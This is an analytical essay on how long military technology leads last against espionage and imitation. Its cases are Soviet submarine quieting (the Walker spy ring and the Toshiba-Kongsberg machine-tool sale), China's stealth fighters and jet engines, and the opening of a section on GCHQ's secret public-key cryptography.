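Light and radar barely penetrate seawater, so navies find submerged submarines mainly by sound. Active sonar sends out a pulse and listens for the echo, but the pulse also warns the target. Passive sonar only listens, so a submarine's crew may never know that someone has heard them.

A nuclear submarine's pumps, turbines and generators shake the hull at steady frequencies, producing tones that a computer can pick out of the background noise from far away. Water flowing past the hull adds to the noise. If the propeller turns fast enough, the pressure on its blades falls so low that bubbles form and collapse loudly, which engineers call cavitation. Even at low speed, each blade makes a low-pitched pulse as it passes through water that the submarine's fin and rudders have disturbed. Designers can quieten the machinery by mounting it on a flexibly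 supported platform called a raft, and the propeller by curving its blades so that they enter the disturbed water gradually.

A simple case shows how much quietness is worth. Suppose that sound spreads equally in all directions, which physicists call spherical spreading. In decibels, a scale on which every 10 units means ten times the power, the level at a distance of r metres is:

*level at the listener = level at one metre − 20 × log₁₀(r)*

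Now suppose that two submarines have identical sonar, which can detect any sound above 80 decibels. The numbers are invented.

| | Loud submarine | Quiet submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Noise at one metre | 160 decibels | 140 decibels |
| Loss before the other crew can no longer hear it | 80 decibels | 60 decibels |
| Distance at which the other crew can hear it | 10,000 metres | 1,000 metres |

Making a submarine 20 decibels quieter reduces the distance at which it can be heard tenfold, whatever the original distance. If a loud submarine can be heard from 10 kilometres away, the crew of the quieter one can detect it at that distance and approach to within one kilometre before anyone hears them.

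Quieter submarines have just as large an effect on a navy trying to guard a wide passage. *The Third Battle* (Cote, 2000), a history of American anti-submarine warfare, describes early plans for lines of submarines spaced at twice the range of their sonar. With a sonar range of 10 kilometres, 20 submarines could cover a 400-kilometre gap. If the enemy's submarines became 20 decibels quieter, the same gap would need 200.

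In the real ocean, differences in temperature and pressure bend sound and can trap it in a deep channel, where it spreads sideways but hardly up or down. A 20-decibel cut would then reduce detection range a hundredfold if the water absorbed no sound, but it absorbs some, so the cut matters less at long range. A submarine's noise also varies with its speed and with frequency, so one number can't fully describe it. The example also assumes both crews hear equally well, but a quiet submarine usually hears better because its own noise doesn't drown out the target.

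### An advantage that lasted about twenty years

By around 1960 the US Navy had built its defences on passive listening. Its most important tool was SOSUS, a network of microphones on the seabed. In 1961 SOSUS tracked an American missile submarine, the George Washington, across the Atlantic to Britain. The next year microphones off Barbados picked up a Soviet nuclear submarine as it passed between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, thousands of kilometres away.

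The first Soviet nuclear submarines, which went to sea from 1958, had two fast-turning propellers and were very loud. The next generation, from 1968, was still easy to track, and by the early 1970s the American advantage had grown by some measures. American experts kept wrongly predicting quieter Soviet submarines. One Navy official recalled that they had staked their reputations on a quiet Delta-class submarine in 1976 and "lost a lot of credibility" when it turned out to be noisy.

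The Victor III, which the Soviet Navy deployed in 1978, was the first to surprise the Americans by being quiet, though they did not grasp its full significance until 1981. The Akula followed in the mid-1980s and was about as quiet as many of the American submarines then in service. The American lead depends on the comparison:

| What the Soviets matched | First American submarine | First Soviet submarine | Lead |
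|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery on rafts | Thresher, 1961 | Probably Victor III, 1978 | 17 years |
| Overall noise of the Sturgeon class | 1967 | Akula, about 1985 | About 18 years |
| Overall noise of the early Los Angeles class | 1976 | Akula, about 1985 | About 9 years |

The newest American submarines were still quieter than the Akula, and most of the Soviet fleet was much louder.

The lead did not rest on any great technical secret. In 1965 Robert Morse, the Navy's research chief, told Congress that there was "no real magic" in American quieting and that the Soviets would eventually do the same. He credited attention to every piece of machinery and how it was mounted. When a new American submarine, the Gurnard, was surprisingly noisy, the Navy found many small imperfections in suppliers' parts but no flaw in the design. Photographs of the drawings would not have taught a spy how to make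 hundreds of suppliers more careful.

American engineers could also test their own submarines against SOSUS, which sometimes revealed a worn part that needed replacing. Soviet designers knew much less about how their submarines sounded to American listeners. To keep it that way, the US Navy limited the SOSUS information it shared with its own forces, and crews following up a SOSUS contact used only passive sensors so that the Soviet submarine would not notice them.

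### What Walker sold

Walker was well placed to give this away. In October 1967 he was a watch officer at the Atlantic submarine headquarters in Norfolk, Virginia, and was losing money on a bar. He copied a secret document, drove to Washington and walked into the Soviet embassy. USNI News' *The Navy's Biggest Betrayal* (2014) takes the 1967 date from Walker and two of his KGB handlers, but the official American account, *The Walker Spy Ring*, puts the visit in late 1968.

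The KGB officers suspected a trap, but Walker had brought a list of the next month's settings for an American encryption machine. They compared the list's markings with papers from another spy and concluded that it was genuine. The KGB station chief also found it reassuring that Walker wanted money and did not profess any love for communism. Most of the atomic spies had believed in communism, and Moscow hardly needed to pay them.

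In January 1968 Walker supplied settings for another encryption machine, the KW-7. Later that month North Korea seized an American spy ship, the Pueblo, with a KW-7 and its manuals on board, and Soviet experts hurried to examine the captured material. A KGB officer who defected in 1985 said the information from Walker's ring had let the Soviets decipher more than a million messages.

Walker retired from the Navy in 1976 but kept spying through others. He had already recruited Jerry Whitworth, a friend and Navy radioman who eventually earned at least $332,000 from spying. His brother Arthur gave him two documents from a defence contractor, and his son Michael copied more than 1,500 on an aircraft carrier. The KGB objected to new recruits, and had warned Walker from the start not to tell his family anything.

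His wife, Barbara, found out within a year. She told the FBI only in November 1984, after their divorce, and the agent who interviewed her noted that she was drinking vodka and recommended no further action. A supervisor found the report during a routine check of inactive files. The FBI arrested Walker on 20 May 1985, after about 17 years in which American counterintelligence had not known there was a leak. He and Arthur received life sentences, Whitworth 365 years and Michael 25 years.

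The ring's effect on submarines is harder to establish than its effect on codes. The Independent reported that Walker's information helped Moscow make its submarines harder to detect. A September 1987 column in the U.S. Naval Institute's magazine passed on the suggestion that the Soviets had long had access to Western ideas about quieting, but began to apply them only after Walker forced them to accept that their submarines were extremely noisy.

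That is plausible, because the Soviet Union became much more serious about quieting its submarines some years after Walker started spying. New submarines take years to design and build, so a decision in the early 1970s could well have produced the Victor III in 1978. But Moscow may have learned the same thing in other ways. By 1975, according to American newspaper reports that Cote cites, it was sending some of its best attack submarines into the Atlantic, perhaps to protect missile submarines that had been patrolling alone. Soviet commanders evidently knew by then that the missile submarines were vulnerable, but it is unclear how much of this they learned from Walker.

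If Walker did start the quieting programme, he may have saved the Soviet Navy several years without passing on a single design.

### Eight machines with false papers

The rules of CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, barred the sale of machines for making propellers to the Soviet Union. CoCom was a Paris-based forum in which Japan and most of the Western allies agreed on what not to sell to communist countries. Each government enforced the rules at home. Wicken (1988), in the Norwegian defence study *Stille propell i storpolitisk storm*, points out that in practice customs officers checked companies' paperwork and seldom their goods.

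CoCom allowed machine tools to have no more than two axes, the independent directions in which a machine can move or turn its cutter and the metal at the same time. The blades of a large submarine propeller curve in several directions at once, and the machines Moscow wanted had nine axes.

Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company half owned by the electronics firm Toshiba, turned down a similar Soviet order in the mid-1970s. According to a report by an American law firm that Toshiba hired, Toshiba Machine then watched in frustration as a French company, Ratier-Forest, apparently took the business. When the Soviets came back in 1979, Time reported, Toshiba Machine's president told his export manager to do what was necessary to get the order.

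The Soviets asked for computer controllers from Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a Norwegian state arms company. Kongsberg had been illegally exporting other controllers to the Soviet Union since 1974. Its computer division was close to bankruptcy. Wicken adds that many European engineers saw CoCom as a way of protecting American industry.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1978 | The Soviet Navy deploys the Victor III |
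| April 1981 | The Soviets order four nine-axis machines from Toshiba Machine for about $17 million; Kongsberg signs a contract for the controllers, worth about $2 million |
| April 1983 | They order four five-axis machines for $10.7 million |
| December 1983 | Two of the nine-axis machines are in place at the Baltic shipyard in Leningrad |
| Late 1984 | The five-axis machines are running |
| About 1985 | The first Akula appears |
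| December 1985 | A Japanese trader tells CoCom about the sale |

The nine-axis machines were two storeys high and could shape propellers about 10 metres across. Toshiba Machine told the Japanese trade ministry that they were a simpler two-axis model for a civilian electricity project in Leningrad. When Soviet officials visited the factory, engineers demonstrated only the simple functions during working hours and the rest after the other staff had gone home. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) records that the five-axis machines were shipped as drilling machines, and that Kongsberg labelled its equipment as spare parts.

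The trader who informed CoCom was Hitori Kumagai, the Moscow representative of a small company that had helped arrange the deal. He had lost his job and, by one account, had first demanded money from Toshiba to keep quiet. The Japanese ministry's first inquiry failed because the executives all told the same false story, while employees burned documents in the factory furnaces. The police got involved only after the press reported the deal in March 1987.

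The legal penalties were light. Japan's statute of limitations on the machine sales had expired before the arrests, so the court dealt with the parts and software supplied later. In March 1988 it fined Toshiba Machine 2 million yen, about $15,700, and gave two executives suspended sentences of 10 and 12 months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*. Japan had also banned the company from exporting to communist countries for a year, which was estimated to cost it more than $100 million, though the government later lifted the ban for China. Two senior executives of the parent company resigned. In the United States, members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with a sledgehammer for the cameras. Norway shut down Kongsberg's trading company and charged its manager.

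### Whether the machines made Soviet submarines quiet

American politicians claimed that the machines had cut the noise of Soviet submarines to a twentieth of its previous level and that new detection equipment would cost $30 billion. One congressman told a Japanese minister that the Navy would need 30 more submarines at $1 billion each. Other estimates of the damage ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion, so nobody seems to have known the real figure.

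American officials disagreed about why Soviet submarines had become quieter. John Lehman, the Navy secretary, said that Walker's ring was "in no small measure" responsible. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, blamed the Toshiba machine tools. Melvyn Paisley, an assistant Navy secretary, told Congress that the Soviets mostly hadn't stolen or bought their submarine advances from the United States, though by Wicken's account he made exceptions for acoustics and production technology.

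The dates do not support the claim that the Toshiba machines first made Soviet submarines quieter. Toshiba delivered the first machines five years after the Victor III went to sea, and in 1984 the Navy's chief, Admiral James Watkins, told Congress that the Victor III was quieter than the Navy had estimated. Yet in the Los Angeles Times' 1987 report *Toshiba*, one US official insisted that Soviet submarines "started to get silent only after the Toshiba stuff went in". By 1988, American officials were contradicting each other about whether Soviet propellers had become quieter before or after the sale.

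A twentyfold reduction could also have come from gradual improvement. Norway's defence research institute estimated that many small changes had halved the noise of Soviet submarines every three years since the late 1960s. At that rate, noise falls to a twentieth in about 13 years. If the twentyfold figure refers to sound power, it is a cut of 13 decibels, which reduces the detection range to a little over a fifth of its earlier value, assuming spherical spreading. The institute had worked closely with Kongsberg for decades, so it was not neutral, but its view of quieting as a long series of small steps is similar to Morse's.

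The French machines make it harder to judge how much the Toshiba sale helped Moscow. Toshiba's employees said they saw some when they installed their own equipment in 1983, though Toshiba had an obvious reason to draw attention to someone else's earlier sale. The French company's successor could not rule out a sale in the 1970s. The Toshiba machines may have been a real advance, but not if Moscow could already cut quiet propellers with the French ones.

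The best argument that the machines mattered concerns the Akula. Watkins said in 1984 that the Navy needed better equipment for hearing the low pulse of propeller blades. Cote infers that the Soviets had by then quietened the Victor III's machinery, so the propeller was one of the main sounds that gave it away. He thinks the Toshiba machines let the Soviets make curved blades that reduced this pulse. The Akula had both quiet machinery and a better propeller, and SOSUS could not reliably find it.

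Specialists whom Wicken cites doubted that the Soviets needed the machines to make quiet propellers. Soviet researchers probably already knew what a quiet propeller should look like, and skilled workers could finish one by hand, as American yards still largely did. But hand finishing was slow, and the Soviet Navy had about 300 submarines. On this view, the machines mainly helped the Soviets make good propellers in quantity.

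According to the column in the U.S. Naval Institute's magazine, the number of propellers the Soviets could make mattered because a navy can fit a new propeller to an old submarine. Most other quieting has to go in when the submarine is built. The Soviets did not need to copy the machines, since one or two could cut enough propellers to make a large difference. There was a story that American crews had followed a noisy Soviet submarine into port and heard it come out much quieter. A new propeller could explain that, but so could repairs to the machinery.

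The evidence best fits the specialists' view. The machines probably did little to speed up production of the first quiet Soviet submarine, the Akula, because its design must have been well advanced before the machines were running. They may have saved the Soviets some years in fitting better propellers to the rest of the fleet.

Weinberger's department also had a motive for emphasising the machines. In early 1987 Congress and American industry were pressing to loosen export controls, and Wicken argues that the Pentagon office in charge of those controls publicised the case to keep them from being loosened.

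### China's submarines and Russian help

China has had nuclear submarines for decades, but they have been loud. In 2009 US naval intelligence published a comparison of Chinese and Russian submarines. The Federation of American Scientists reported the result under the title *China's newest nuclear submarines are noisier than 1970s-era Soviet nuclear submarines*. On that evidence, China was more than 30 years behind the Soviet Union in making submarines quiet.

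The public evidence has barely improved since then. Breaking Defense (2026) reported in February on a think-tank study which found that China's Type 093 attack submarines and Type 094 missile submarines were still relatively easy to track. The study suggested that this was why the Type 094s seemed to stay in the South China Sea, where other Chinese forces could protect them. But its judgement about noise still rested on the 2009 comparison.

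China has since built quieter submarines. Mike Brookes, the head of US naval intelligence, told a congressional commission that China had launched at least six improved Type 093 submarines since 2022 (Brookes 2026, *Testimony of RADM Mike Brookes*). Their propellers sit inside a duct, which reduces noise. He expected the next generation, the Type 095 attack submarine and the Type 096 missile submarine, to be much quieter. These should enter service between the late 2020s and the 2030s. Satellite pictures from 9 February 2026 appear to show the first Type 095 in the water at a shipyard in Huludao (Rahmat 2026, *China begins outfitting first Type 095 nuclear attack submarine*).

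Walker may have told Moscow that the Americans could hear its submarines, but Chinese planners already know that theirs can be detected. Brookes said that Chinese military academics write about the high risk of American sensors detecting their submarines as they leave port.

Russia is the most likely source of outside help. It sold China quiet diesel submarines decades ago, and Chinese engineers copied parts of them. Mike Studeman, a former head of US naval intelligence, reported suspicions in his testimony that Russians have also helped with the construction, quieting and propulsion of the Types 095 and 096, but he offered no proof (Studeman, 2026). Research described in Taipei Times (2023) found signs of "imitative innovation" based on Russian technology, including internal quieting devices. The Type 096 also looked large enough to carry its machinery on a raft, as Russian submarines do.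 Asia Financial reported that Christopher Carlson, a retired American naval officer who worked on the research, doubted that China had obtained Russia's very latest technology.

Other parts of the design may be China's own. A Chinese admiral has described an electric drive for the Type 095 that would remove the noisy gears between the turbine and the propeller. RUSI's *Chinese Submarine Warfare* still placed China a generation behind Russia in reactors and engines.

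Studeman suspects that Russia shares only technology one or two generations older than its best. A chip supplier could keep a customer permanently behind this way, because each generation of chips is much more powerful than the last. But quieting has a limit, since a submarine that is already quieter than the sea around it gains little from becoming quieter. Admiral Kinnard McKee, who ran the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, predicted in 1986 that American and Soviet submarines would converge until "nobody will be able to find a submarine with anything". The Akula's technology is now about 40 years old, but it was good enough to defeat SOSUS in the 1980s. If China reaches that level, its submarines may be very hard to find by listening, even without Russia's best technology.

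## Stealth aircraft: an American lead and Chinese theft

Aircraft hide from radar for much the same reason that submarines hide from sonar, but it is harder to do. A radar sends out radio waves and waits for the echo, and the waves weaken on the way to the target and again on the way back. For a given radar, the strength of the echo is:

*echo strength = constant × σ ÷ R⁴*

Here R is the distance to the aircraft and σ is its radar cross-section, a measure of how large it appears on radar. Because of the fourth power, halving the cross-section cuts the radar's detection range by only 16%. In 1974 the US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set out to cut that range to a tenth. This meant making the cross-section 10,000 times smaller, as Westwick (2021) explains in *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies*.

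Shape matters most to stealth. Tilted flat panels or chosen curves reflect most of the radio waves away from the radar, and special coatings absorb some of the rest. Before building an aircraft, designers have to calculate how its shape will scatter these waves. In 1962, Pyotr Ufimtsev, a physicist at the Soviet defence ministry's main radar institute, openly published a way to account for gaps in the existing theory. A US Air Force programme that translated Soviet technical literature brought his work to American designers.

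Westwick gives more of the credit for recognising the theory's importance to engineers at Northrop, although the story is usually told about its rival, Lockheed. Lockheed's secret aircraft division, the Skunk Works, built the first stealth aircraft.

The Soviet Union had this theory first, yet it never put a stealth aircraft into service. The Americans could combine the theory with other research and equipment. Since the 1950s the Air Force had paid for research on how objects scatter radar, and it had built test ranges that could measure very faint echoes. Lockheed and Northrop had their own computer programs for calculating those echoes. Stealthy shapes also tend to be unstable in flight, so the aircraft needed computers that could make corrections faster than a pilot could.

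### A secret that Moscow read about in magazines

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1962 | Ufimtsev publishes his theory |
| 1974 | The American stealth programme begins |
| 1975 | The Soviet Union knows about it |
| December 1977 | Lockheed's demonstrator, Have Blue, first flies |
| October 1983 | The F-117 attack aircraft enters service |
| November 1988 | The Pentagon discloses the F-117 |
| January 1991 | F-117s bomb Baghdad in the Gulf War |
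| March 1999 | Serbian forces shoot down an F-117 |
| December 2005 | The F-22 fighter enters service |
| January 2011 | China's J-20 fighter first flies |
| Autumn 2017 | The J-20 enters service |

Soviet officials learned of the American stealth programme from the US trade press, including Aviation Week, within a year of the first studies. The programme had begun at the lowest level of secrecy, and the Pentagon moved it to the highest only in 1976.

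After that, secrecy worked much better. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, announced in 1980 that stealth existed, but the F-117 stayed secret for another eight years. The United States did not tell even Britain about it until late 1985. In 1984 Thomas Cavanagh, a Northrop engineer with debts, offered stealth documents to two men he took for Soviet agents, but they worked for the FBI.

Press leaks were not always useful to Moscow either. Published estimates of the radar cross-section of the B-2, Northrop's stealth bomber, ranged from 5 square metres to a millionth of a square metre. By the formula above, the distance at which a Soviet radar could detect the bomber would differ by a factor of 47 between those two estimates.

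Security added perhaps 15% to the cost of the B-2 and separated its designers from the workers who built it. But it also kept auditors and most of Congress away, and Lockheed built the F-117 in 31 months.

Nobody shot down an F-117 in the Gulf War. On 27 March 1999 a Serbian crew brought one down with a Soviet missile designed around 1960, and experts from Russia and China later examined the wreckage. This is the first known time a rival had access to the technology itself, 21 years after Have Blue first flew.

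The wreck was less useful than it might seem. The F-117's shape was already visible in photographs, and the design was more than 20 years old. Examiners could analyse the coating but would still have had to learn how to make and apply it. Lockheed's materials changed with temperature, pressure and humidity, and one manager compared them to living creatures with a metabolism. Gilli and Gilli repeat a Lockheed story in which three screws protruding less than an eighth of an inch spoiled the aircraft's stealth.

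### What China stole

The best-documented theft began in October 2008. Su Bin, a Chinese aviation businessman, worked with two hackers from China's air force who broke into the networks of Boeing and other American companies. A hacker would send Su a list of folders, and Su would choose which files to copy, then translate some of them into Chinese.

 

Su and the hackers also wrote reports for a Chinese military intelligence department on what the data was worth. The hackers needed someone like Su because they could break into a network without knowing which aircraft drawings mattered.

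Their main prize was the C-17, a large military transport aircraft. In a report quoted in the FBI's 2014 criminal complaint, the hackers claimed to have taken about 630,000 files on it. They put their costs at 2.7 million yuan, roughly $400,000, and the cost of developing the C-17 at $3.4 billion. They were advertising their work, and the comparison left out the cost of turning the files into an aircraft. The group also took data on American fighters. Su, who admitted he had hoped to sell the stolen data, was sentenced to 46 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Conspired to Hack into U.S. Defense Contractors' Systems Sentenced*.

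China's large transport, the Y-20, first flew in January 2013, but with Russian engines. Boeing bought the C-17's engines from Pratt & Whitney, so Boeing's files probably contained little about how to make the engines.

Noshir Gowadia, who had helped design the B-2's propulsion system at Northrop before leaving in 1986, sold China knowledge he carried in his head. Between 2003 and 2005 he travelled to China and designed an exhaust nozzle that made a cruise missile harder for heat-seeking weapons to find. China paid him at least $110,000, and in 2011 a court in Hawaii sentenced him to 32 years in prison. His knowledge was still valuable 17 years after he left Northrop, whereas a chip designer's knowledge from 1986 would have been nearly worthless by 2003.

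Other thefts concerned engines. Yu Long worked from 2008 to 2014 at a research centre belonging to Pratt & Whitney's parent company, partly on the engines of the F-22 and F-35 fighters. He used his employer's documents to get a research job in China. In a plan he sent to recruiters, he wrote that his work would "help China to mature its own aircraft engines". He took a company hard drive to China in 2014. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Admits to Stealing Sensitive Military Program Documents From United Technologies*, the drive held files from projects he had never worked on, so his employer had not compartmentalised them well. He also had Rolls-Royce documents, which that company had shared with others in an Air Force effort to make certain metals cheaper. He pleaded guilty in 2016.

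Chinese intelligence officers recruited insiders too. American prosecutors alleged in 2018 that officers from Jiangsu province had used two employees at a French engine maker's office in Suzhou to help hackers get into its network. Their colleague Xu Yanjun tried to obtain General Electric's methods for making fan blades from composite materials. The FBI lured him to Belgium, and in 2022 an American court sentenced him to 20 years in prison. Both cases involved airliner engines, though some of the skills also apply to military engines.

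Court cases cover only a small part of what China took. Gilli and Gilli report that hackers accessed about 50 terabytes of data in 2007, 2009 and 2011, including designs of American stealth fighters. But the amount of data is a poor guide to its value. *Chinese Cyber Espionage* (Ellis 2015), a thesis by a US Air Force captain, compared how China had acquired its modern weapons and concluded that most came from sources other than hacking, such as foreign purchases, traditional spying and its own research.

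The dates also limit how much the known thefts can have helped the J-20. China began the programme in the late 1990s and flew the aircraft in January 2011, so its designers must have settled the basic shape before they could have used most of this material. Earlier thefts may have gone undetected, and the stolen files could have improved later versions. James Anderson, a former Pentagon official, said in Latin Times' *China stole US military technology* that espionage had made the J-20 more advanced than it would otherwise have been, but he did not say that it had arrived sooner.

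### How long the American lead lasted

The J-20 first flew while Robert Gates, then US defence secretary, was visiting China, and The Washington Times (2022) reports that he took the timing as an insult. China developed its second stealth fighter, the J-35, from a prototype that first flew in October 2012. The air force version, the J-35A, appeared in public in 2024 and seems to have entered service around 2025.

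| Aircraft compared | First flights | Lead | Entry into service | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-117 and J-20 | 1977 and 2011 | 33 years | 1983 and 2017 | 34 years |
| F-22 and J-20 | 1990 and 2011 | 20 years | 2005 and 2017 | 12 years |
| F-35 and J-35 | 2000 and 2012 | 12 years | 2015 and about 2025 | About 10 years |

The first flights are those of demonstrators or prototypes where these came first.

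The top row gives the lead in having any stealth aircraft. It is the longest lead in the historical cases so far, but it probably exaggerates how hard the technology was for China, which started work on a stealth fighter only in the late 1990s. The F-22 is a better match for the J-20, since both are fast fighters with modern sensors.

The 12-year figure assumes that the J-20 of 2017 was comparable to the F-22. Gilli and Gilli deny this, citing anonymous Chinese sources who said that China had rushed the J-20 into service with known shortcomings. Gilli and Gilli also point to features at its sides and rear that would make it easier to detect. If a comparable aircraft must have an engine as good as the F-22's, the lead was longer than 12 years and may not have ended.

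A long lead in stealth aircraft does not guarantee that the aircraft can get through a rival's defences. A US Air Force researcher quoted in Military Times' *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (2026) warned that China's defences were formidable even against the F-35 and B-2. He attributed this to the way China combines data from many radars, passive detectors and satellites, rather than to any single radar or missile.

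### Why engines held China back

The gas that drives a fighter engine's turbine is hotter than the melting point of the turbine's metal blades. Manufacturers therefore grow each blade as a single crystal, which resists heat and strain better than ordinary metal, and give it tiny channels for cooling air. Small impurities in the metal or slight errors in the cooling holes can destroy the engine, and in some parts of the engine an error of a tenth of a millimetre matters.

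A stolen drawing gives the dimensions of a blade but does not necessarily show how to cast thousands of them without flaws. Stolen designs may also be out of date or contain instructions that make no sense to outsiders, Mauro Gilli said in *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way* (Gady 2019).

Besides stolen drawings, China had access to Rolls-Royce engines in the 1970s, bought Russian ones later and spent about $22 billion on fighter engines between 2010 and 2015. Yet at one point the Chinese engines in a copy of a Russian fighter reportedly needed an overhaul every 30 hours, compared with every 400 hours for the Russian engines. The WS-15, the engine intended for the J-20, exploded in a ground test in 2015. The first J-20s flew with Russian engines, and three of the four on display at the Zhuhai air show in 2018 still had them.

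In *Chasing the Chimera of the Indigenous Jet Fighter*, Sirrs drew on the earlier fighter programmes of Argentina, Egypt and India, and also expected engines to hold China back.

China has since solved part of its engine problem. *China's state media gives key details on China's upgraded J-20A* (Li, 2026) reports that J-20s with Chinese engines appeared at Zhuhai in 2021. The engines were versions of the older WS-10, which produces up to about 35,000 pounds of thrust. The newer WS-15 should produce 36,000 to 40,000 pounds and let the J-20 cruise above the speed of sound without burning extra fuel in its exhaust, as the F-22 can.

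A J-20 prototype reportedly flew with two WS-15 engines in 2023. But the upgraded J-20As that rehearsed at Zhuhai on 4 December 2026 still had WS-10s. Newdick (2026), in *China's Upgraded J-20A Stealth Fighter Makes Its Zhuhai Debut*, thinks this could mean that the WS-15 still has problems, or that the latest WS-10 is good enough. He says it is unclear how many aircraft have the new engine.

Three days later, China's state engine company unveiled a powerful fighter engine called Tianshan, which may be the WS-15 under another name. Xinhua's *China's flagship airshow opens with advanced military equipment making public debuts* (2026) reported that some Chinese fighters already use the engine, and relayed the company's claim that it performs about as well as leading foreign engines. That claim needs better evidence, because Xinhua is state media and air shows are sales events.

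One detail does suggest real progress. In 2014, according to the research plan that listed Yu Long as leader, China could not make blisks, engine parts that combine the blades and their disc in a single piece. The Tianshan has both blisks and single-crystal blades, according to *China's new-generation high-thrust Tianshan turbofan engine reaches internationally advanced standards* (Liang, 2026).

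### The argument over whether theft still works

Gilli and Gilli argue, using the J-20 as a test case, that weapons have become so complex that a state must already have an advanced arms industry to copy them. In the First World War, Rolls-Royce went from making cars to delivering a very good aircraft engine within a year, but a modern car company could not do the same. The knowledge is also spread across many more people. About 50 engineers designed the F-117, while more than 6,000 worked on the F-35, so one defector could bring only a small part of what a rival needs.

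Their component counts for combat aircraft may overstate how much complexity has grown since the 1940s. The counts rise from hundreds in the 1930s to tens of thousands in the 1950s and 300,000 in the 2010s, but Tupolev's engineers had already measured about 105,000 parts in the B-29 by 1946. Software grew more, from 1,000 lines of code in a fighter of 1958 to 5.6 million in the F-35.

"Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet" compares China's effort to build a stealth fighter with Germany's response to HMS Dreadnought, the British battleship of 1906 that made every earlier one obsolete. German yards had known of the idea behind the Dreadnought since 1903 but kept designing ships of the older type until late 1905. Germany still matched it within three to five years. It could draw on the skills of its civilian industry, and six inches of Krupp armour protected a ship about as well as eight inches from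 a British competitor. China had far more access to foreign technology than Germany did, but after 20 years its fighter was still inferior to the American one.

The political scientist Robert Farley objected to comparing stealth with the Dreadnought in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth Seeking Military Technological Superiority* (2019). He argued that the Dreadnought rearranged existing technologies, whereas stealth required new research. Japan and the United States had thought of such a ship before Britain but built theirs more slowly. He suggested precision-guided weapons as a better modern equivalent, and China had mastered those more successfully than stealth.

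Gilli and Gilli replied in *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) that the science of stealth was old too. Ufimtsev had published in 1962, American professors had written about stealth since the 1980s, and China had examined the F-117 wreck and spied on a huge scale, yet nobody had matched the United States. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the basic idea was the obstacle, but it does not address Farley's point about the choice of cases. One easy copy from 1906 and one difficult copy from the 2010s cannot show that copying in general has become harder.

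The scholars they had criticised included Michael Horowitz, another political scientist. They quoted his earlier view that specific technologies are not difficult to copy, and his warning that military technology could become more "lootable" as it drew more on commercial products. He and Shahryar Pasandideh challenged the article in the same journal, in an exchange published as *Military-Technological Imitation and Rising Powers* (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, 2019). Horowitz's warning matters most for software and commercial electronics, about which the fighter case provides little evidence.

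The objection that Gilli and Gilli heard most often was that a determined state will find a way to get the technology. Mauro Gilli answered that China had worked on this type of engine since the 1980s and spent more than $20 billion in a decade, yet its engineers still could not explain why their best engines exploded. He thought that even a determined state could not gain the necessary experience quickly, however much it spent.

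Their claim that imitation saved China little time or money is weaker. They quote an estimate by Gabe Collins and Andrew Erickson that a J-20 costs $100 million to $120 million and an F-22 about $143 million. They describe the saving as 14 to 20%, but those prices give 16 to 30%. An aircraft's price also depends heavily on wages and on how many the factory builds, and is weak evidence of what China saved on research.

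The F-22 and the J-20 each took about 20 years from the start of the programme to service, but this comparison doesn't show how much time theft saved China. In the late 1990s China's experience of building combat aircraft was limited to Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s, so matching the American pace on its first stealth fighter could mean that theft and foreign help saved it many years. It could also mean that the American programme was slow, since the Soviet threat that justified the F-22 disappeared soon after the prototype flew. Nobody has published a convincing estimate of the time saved.

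### What has happened since 2019

Later events support Gilli and Gilli on engines. China had the Yu Long documents, or at least access to them, by 2014, and 12 years later it is still unclear how widely it uses an engine in the F-22's class. Its engines improved through decades of testing and production. Testimony from 2014 in USCC's *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, published by a US congressional commission, made a similar point about Chinese weapons in general. It attributed their improvement to better Chinese manufacturing combined with foreign technology, and named foreign investment as the largest source of that technology.

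Their forecast has held up less well. They expected American superiority to last because the skills needed to build stealth aircraft were hard to acquire, though Andrea Gilli acknowledged that some countries might eventually catch up. China has acquired many of those skills. By most outside estimates it has now built more J-20s than the 187 operational F-22s the US Air Force bought, and it has a second stealth fighter in service. It has also developed a stealth combat drone, the GJ-11. Newdick (2026), in *China Lifts The Veil On Its GJ-11 Mysterious Dragon Stealth UCAV*, reported in November that Beijing was publicising the drone's first live-fire strike and its flights alongside J-20s.

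The number of aircraft each side has does not show whether Chinese stealth fighters are as good as American ones. The two have never fought each other, and neither government publishes its fighters' true radar cross-sections. A J-20 could still be much easier to detect than an F-22.

The newest Chinese designs are harder to explain as copies. In December 2024 a large stealth aircraft with three engines and no tail, which outsiders call the J-36, appeared over Chengdu. No publicly known American aircraft has this layout. The J-36 was still in testing in September 2026, and *China's Recent J-36 Heavy Stealth Tactical Jet Testing Offers New Insights* (Trevithick, 2026) describes continuing changes to its design. The US may still be ahead, because the US Air Force says it flew experimental aircraft for its own next fighter, the F-47, some years before the J-36 appeared.

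## Secret cryptography: cases where secrecy held

Most of the secrets described so far are famous because a rival got hold of them. For balance, this section covers three that held, all from cryptography, the making and breaking of codes. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, invented a new kind of encryption in the early 1970s. IBM and America's National Security Agency (NSA) knew a powerful way of attacking ciphers by 1974. During the Second World War, codebreakers at Bletchley Park in England read German messages, and the public did not learn that they had done so until 1974.

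Outsiders rediscovered the first two secrets and a spy gave the third to Moscow, but each stayed hidden from somebody for a long time.

### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, often by courier. The US government moved tons of keys around the world, according to Singh's *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography*. With public-key cryptography, each person creates a pair of keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can read it.

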